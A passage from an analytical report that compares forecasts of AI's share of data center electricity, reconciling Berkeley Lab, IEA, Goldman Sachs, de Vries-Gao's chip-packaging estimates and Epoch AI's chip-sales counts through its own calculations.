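The two projections are hard to combine. Adding Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh to the 519 TWh implied by the IEA's April tables for the rest of the world gives 1,168 TWh, far above even the Lift-Off Case for 2030. If all the U.S. electricity that Berkeley Lab projects beyond the IEA's figure went to AI-focused data centers, their worldwide share would rise from 49% to 59% (calculated here).

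Berkeley Lab's and the IEA's projections for 2030 may differ much less on AI's share of U.S. data center electricity than on the total. Berkeley Lab projects about 120 TWh for IT equipment other than AI servers. If the IEA expects the same, its 345 TWh for IT equipment leaves 225 TWh for AI servers, or 53% of its U.S. total, close to Berkeley Lab's 55%. But Berkeley Lab projects that conventional servers will use only slightly more electricity in 2030 than in 2023, while the IEA projects that their use will grow 9% a year worldwide. At that rate, U.S. conventional servers would go from about 60 TWh in 2024 to about 100 TWh in 2030, and AI servers' share of the IEA's U.S. total would be about 45% (calculated here).

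## AI's part of power demand, from market forecasts and chip supply

Berkeley Lab and the IEA both start their estimates from servers. Investment banks also forecast AI's part of power demand, mainly to advise investors, and a few researchers estimate it from the number of AI chips that factories can make. In the best-known bank forecast, Goldman Sachs predicted in 2024 that AI would account for about 19% of the world's data center power demand in 2028. That forecast now looks too low, probably by a wide margin.

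### The 19% forecast

The figure reached most readers through Goldman Sachs' *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand* (2024), which also put the increase from AI at around 200 TWh "per year between 2023 and 2030". The research behind it, *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge* (Davenport, Singer and colleagues, 2024), forecasts that AI's annual consumption will be about 200 TWh higher in 2030 than in 2023, not that it will grow by 200 TWh every year. Consumption by all data centers would rise by about 650 TWh, or 160%, which implies growth from 406 to 1,056 TWh (calculated here). AI's share in 2030 would be about 20%.

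Davenport and colleagues made two forecasts of AI's power consumption, one from the supply of servers and one from a forecast of demand for AI computing, and combined them, giving the supply forecast more weight. For the supply forecast, they used shipment estimates from Goldman's technology analysts, who expected AI server shipments to grow 76% a year from 2024 to 2026. They divided the shipments into high-power and lower-power machines and assumed that operators replace each server after five years and that power efficiency improves by 5% to 8% a year. For the demand forecast, they assumed that efficiency improves by 8% to 15% a year.

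The two can diverge because no one knew how customers would respond to better machines. Suppose a company plans to buy ten servers, and a new model arrives that is ten times as fast and costs five times as much. If its budget is unlimited, the company still buys ten. If its budget is fixed, it buys two, and if it needs only a fixed amount of computing, it buys one. Goldman's estimates imply that budgets limit how many servers customers buy.

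A separate forecast covers everything other than AI. It assumes that ordinary computing work grows by 12% to 18% a year in the late 2020s, that efficiency improves by only 3% a year, and that AI replaces almost none of this work. Under these assumptions, non-AI demand rises by about 450 TWh, more than twice the increase from AI.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the 19%. The public version of the research is redacted, and it shows the number of AI servers and the power each one uses only in charts. Davenport and colleagues do not say how they weighted the two AI forecasts, or what utilization they used to convert a server's maximum power into annual consumption. They also do not state whether AI's part includes cooling.

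The published figures imply that Goldman's forecast started from a low base. If AI uses 20% of 1,056 TWh in 2030 after growing by 200 TWh, it used about 10 TWh in 2023, or at most little more than 30 TWh allowing for rounding (calculated here). Shehabi and colleagues later estimated more than 40 TWh for AI servers in the United States alone. Even in Goldman's high case, where AI adds 330 TWh, AI accounts for only about 24% of the 2030 total (calculated here).

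### Revisions since 2024

Goldman has raised its forecast of total demand repeatedly.

| Date | Growth to 2030 | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 160% | 2023 |
| February 2025 | 165% | 2023 |
| December 2025 | 175% | 2023 |
| March 2026 | 220% | 2023 |
| September 2026 | 170% | 2025 |

The second and third figures come from Goldman Sachs' *AI to drive 165% increase in data center power demand by 2030* (2025) and *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* (2025), and the 220% comes from its *AI/Data Center Power Demand* (2026). None of these announcements gives a new figure for AI's share of data center electricity.

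The 220% increase amounts to 905 TWh, about 60% of it in the United States, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI capital expenditures surge, the power grid is under more pressure!* (2026). That puts the 2030 total at about 1,316 TWh (calculated here). The analysts had raised their forecast of AI server shipments and now expected more inference to run on high-power servers. The maximum power of Nvidia's Vera Rubin server is 68% higher than that of its Blackwell predecessor, whereas in 2024 the analysts had expected power per AI server to fall later in the decade as buyers moved from training to cheaper, lower-power inference machines.

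September's forecast of 170% growth is another increase, though it looks like a cut because it is measured from 2025 instead of 2023. Zhao Ying (2026) reports in *高盛警告* ("Goldman Sachs warns") that the previous forecast, measured from 2025, was 117%. If that 117% is the March forecast restated, the new one amounts to growth of about 300% from 2023 (calculated here). The conversion is shaky because it implies that data centers used about 600 TWh in 2025, far above the IEA's 485 TWh.

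Goldman kept raising its forecast of the total, but even its original figure for 2030, 1,056 TWh, was higher than the 945 TWh the IEA projected two years later, in April 2026. Goldman's original forecast leaves about 845 TWh for everything except AI, whereas the IEA expects conventional facilities to use 480 TWh and AI-focused ones 465 TWh. Replacing only Goldman's AI figure with the IEA's would raise AI's share in 2030 from 20% to 35%, and replacing only the non-AI figure would raise it to 31% (both calculated here). Goldman's high forecast for ordinary computing therefore contributes about as much to its low AI share as its low forecast for AI does.

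The 19% looks too low even against the IEA's narrower measure, which counts accelerated servers but not their cooling. Those servers already used 15% of data center electricity in 2024. If their share rises at a steady rate to the IEA's 2030 level, it passes 19% in 2026 and reaches about 25% in 2028 (calculated here). Berkeley Lab's figure of 357 TWh for AI servers in the United States in 2030 is also well above Goldman's figure of roughly 210 TWh for the whole world.

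### A market divided by gigawatts

In 2025 Goldman began publishing a different AI share. James Schneider, who covers digital infrastructure for the bank, and his colleagues divide the data center market into AI, cloud computing, and traditional business work such as email and storage. They measure each part in gigawatts.

| Published | Market at the time | AI's part | Market in 2027 | AI's part |
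|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 55 GW | 14% | 84 GW | 27% |
| September 2025 | 62 GW | 13% | 92 GW | 28% |
| December 2025 | | About 15% | | 30% |

The February figures come from Goldman Sachs. Red Hot Cyber's *AI will grow by 50% and so will your anxiety* (2025) reported the 62 GW and how it is divided, Goldman Sachs gives the 92 GW, and *Goldman Sachs warns AI bubble could burst datacenter boom* gives the 28%. In December, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI's share would double to 30% over the next two years. Cloud and traditional work shrink as shares of demand but not in gigawatts. In the February forecast, cloud grows from about 30 to 42 GW and AI from about 8 to 23 GW (calculated here).

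The figures of 30% in 2027 and 19% in 2028 measure different things, so the first is not a correction of the second. The 19% is a share of energy, calculated from AI servers, while the 30% is a share of a market measured in gigawatts, calculated from demand for types of work. The February page calls the 55 GW "power usage" and puts total capacity at 59 GW, so the 55 GW is probably the capacity that customers occupy. Drawing 55 GW continuously would use 482 TWh a year, well above the 415 TWh the IEA estimates for 2024.

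Both shares could be right. AI would have 30% of the capacity and use 19% of the energy if each gigawatt of AI capacity drew, on average, 55% as much power as a gigawatt of other capacity (calculated here). The ratio is about the same in Berkeley Lab's model for 2030, where an AI server draws 36% of its rated power and a conventional hyperscale server draws 65% of its maximum. Nothing in Goldman's publications suggests that its analysts assumed such a difference.

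The boundary between AI and cloud matters more. Cloud companies rent out accelerated servers by the hour and run AI inside their own services. Goldman does not say whether it counts this work as AI or as cloud.

Capacity forecasts also vary within Goldman Sachs. The report behind the 220% forecasts 95 GW of U.S. data center capacity in 2030, but the bank's commodities analysts expect about 95 GW by the end of 2027, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). They assume that 70% of it is in use, which gives a demand of 66 GW. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Goldman thought another 52 GW could come online in 2028. The two 95 GW figures probably count different sets of buildings, because the teams' 2025 capacity figures also differ. The report behind the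 220% gives 32 GW, while the commodities analysts' figures imply about 44 GW at 70% utilization (calculated here).

### From chip packaging to electricity

Companies that run AI hardware could resolve much of the uncertainty about AI's power demand by publishing how much electricity that hardware uses. Google researchers reported that machine learning took 10% to 15% of the company's energy from 2019 to 2021, but Google has since called the distinction between AI and other work "not meaningful". So de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule*, started from chip supply, using a manufacturing step that almost every advanced AI chip has to go through.

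An AI accelerator needs its high-bandwidth memory right beside its processor. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) joins the two on a thin piece of silicon called an interposer, using a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC cuts the interposers from wafers, so the number of wafers it can process limits how many accelerators can be made. This capacity was the industry's tightest bottleneck in 2023 and 2024, and TSMC told investors that it could not meet demand.

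De Vries-Gao starts with analysts' estimates that TSMC had the capacity to package 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. Nvidia used 44% of that capacity in 2023 and 48% in 2024, while AMD used 8% and 10%. The number of chips per wafer depends on the size of each chip's interposer. One wafer is enough for 29 of Nvidia's Hopper chips or 12 of AMD's larger MI300s. In 2024, Nvidia devoted about 115,000 wafers to Hopper, enough for 3.3 million chips. Across all models, Nvidia and AMD's share of the capacity was enough for about 5.8 million accelerators over the two years (total calculated here).

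Multiplying the number of each chip model produced by its rated power, 700 watts for a Hopper, gives 3.8 GW. De Vries-Gao's assumptions about Nvidia's then-new Blackwell chips are cautious. He assumes seven per wafer, while Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated 14, and his total implies a rating of 700 watts each, although some are rated at 1,000. Using both higher values would add about 10% to the total (this report's calculation).

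Nvidia and AMD used only 57% of the packaging capacity over the two years. Much of the rest went to custom chips such as Google's, whose dimensions and power ratings are not public, so the estimate for them is weaker. De Vries-Gao assumes that they need as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which raises the total to 6.7 GW. He then adds 79% for the other parts of a server, based on Nvidia's systems, and reaches 12.0 GW.

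That is rated power. To estimate actual draw, he multiplies by a utilization of 65% and a PUE of 1.2:

12.0 GW × 0.65 × 1.2 = 9.4 GW

Applying the same steps to Nvidia and AMD alone gives 5.3 GW. Over a full year, 5.3 to 9.4 GW comes to 46 to 82 TWh, or 11% to 20% of the IEA's 415 TWh estimate for all data centers.

The 11% to 20% range, often taken as AI's share in 2024, mixes two years. It divides the electricity that chips made in 2023 and 2024 would use if they all ran throughout 2025 by the data center total for 2024. As a share of the 485 TWh that data centers used in 2025, the same chips account for 10% to 17% (calculated here), excluding any chips made in 2025.

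TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again that year. On that basis, de Vries-Gao projected that AI systems could draw 23 GW by the end of 2025, nearly half of what all data centers had drawn in 2024. His university, VU Amsterdam (2025), later shortened this to "up to around 23 gigawatts" in 2025 when it announced his follow-up paper, *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025). But 23 GW is the level at the end of the year. If the draw rose evenly from 9.4 to 23 GW, it averaged about 16 GW, and AI used about 142 TWh, or 29% of the 2025 total (calculated here). The share estimated earlier for the IEA's AI-focused data centers in 2025 is also 29%. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because both calculations are rough.

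### Checking against chips sold

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts chips sold instead of chips packaged. In an analysis published in January 2026, its researchers used financial documents to estimate sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and power losses. The result was about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

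De Vries-Gao's estimate is higher than Epoch AI's when both are broken down into their components, although its 23 GW figure seems lower. Epoch AI describes its own figure as the power needed if every chip ran at full load at once.

| End of 2025 | de Vries-Gao | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, rated power | 16 GW (calculated here) | 12 GW |
| Complete servers, rated power | 29 GW (calculated here) | 21 GW (calculated here) |
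| Whole facilities at full load | 35 GW (calculated here) | 30 GW |
| Average draw at 65% utilization and a PUE of 1.2 | 23 GW | 16 GW (calculated here) |

The table splits Epoch AI's multiplier using the peak PUE of 1.4 from its related work. That leaves a factor of 1.79 for everything in the server besides the accelerators, the same as de Vries-Gao's 79%. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the number and power of the chips. De Vries-Gao projected from TSMC's plans in the first half of 2025, while Epoch AI had sales data for most of the year.

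News reports often do not distinguish capacity from use. Business Today (2026), covering a Stanford report, wrote that AI data centers "were using" about 29.6 GW by late 2025. Even Epoch AI's own guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), says that AI computing "uses" tens of gigawatts. If AI had drawn 30 GW on average in 2025, it would have accounted for more than half of the 55 GW that data centers drew on average that year.

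### Chips that are not running

The main objection to all these estimates is that a chip uses no electricity until someone installs it and connects it to power, and uses much less than its rating when it has little work. De Vries-Gao allows for light workloads with his 65% figure. He makes no deduction for chips that aren't yet running, though he notes that technology companies may struggle to deploy their hardware and that Google had spoken of a "power capacity crisis". He also warns that packaging problems, export controls or weaker demand could slow production. Epoch AI responds that it estimates capacity.

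Delays in getting chips running could matter a great deal because the stock of chips is growing so fast. If it takes six months to get a packaged chip running, de Vries-Gao's 23 GW at the end of 2025 falls to about 16 GW (calculated here). Such delays are plausible, since Goldman Sachs found that only about 72% of U.S. data centers scheduled to open within the following four quarters had opened on time. Extrapolating chip supply over several years makes the problem worse. Research by RAND, cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), put AI's possible power needs at 68 GW in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030, nearly twice the capacity the IEA expects for all IT equipment in 2030.

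The utilization of installed chips is at least as uncertain. De Vries-Gao took his range of 60% to 70% from a press report about the short lifetimes of data center GPUs, and his sensitivity analysis shows that utilization and PUE affect the result most. Multiplying rated power by utilization also assumes that an idle server draws nothing and a busy one draws its full rating, but the measurements Berkeley Lab relies on contradict both assumptions. At 65% of rated power, the servers in Epoch AI's count would draw about 30% of the average power used by all data centers in 2025. At the 36% that Berkeley Lab's assumptions imply for 2030, they would draw about 16% (both shares calculated here). Servers probably averaged more than 36% of rated power in 2025, since Berkeley Lab assumes that inference servers were busier then than they will be in 2030 and that training took a larger share of AI's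 power.

Goldman puts AI at 13% of the 62 GW of data center capacity in September 2025, or about 8 GW, but the AI servers sold by the end of that year had a combined rating of about 21 GW before cooling. Low utilization cannot explain the gap, because an idle server still occupies capacity. Uninstalled chips and sales after September could account for some of it. The rest is probably accelerated servers that Goldman counts as cloud. If so, Goldman's forecast of 30% for 2027 understates the share of capacity that AI hardware will occupy.
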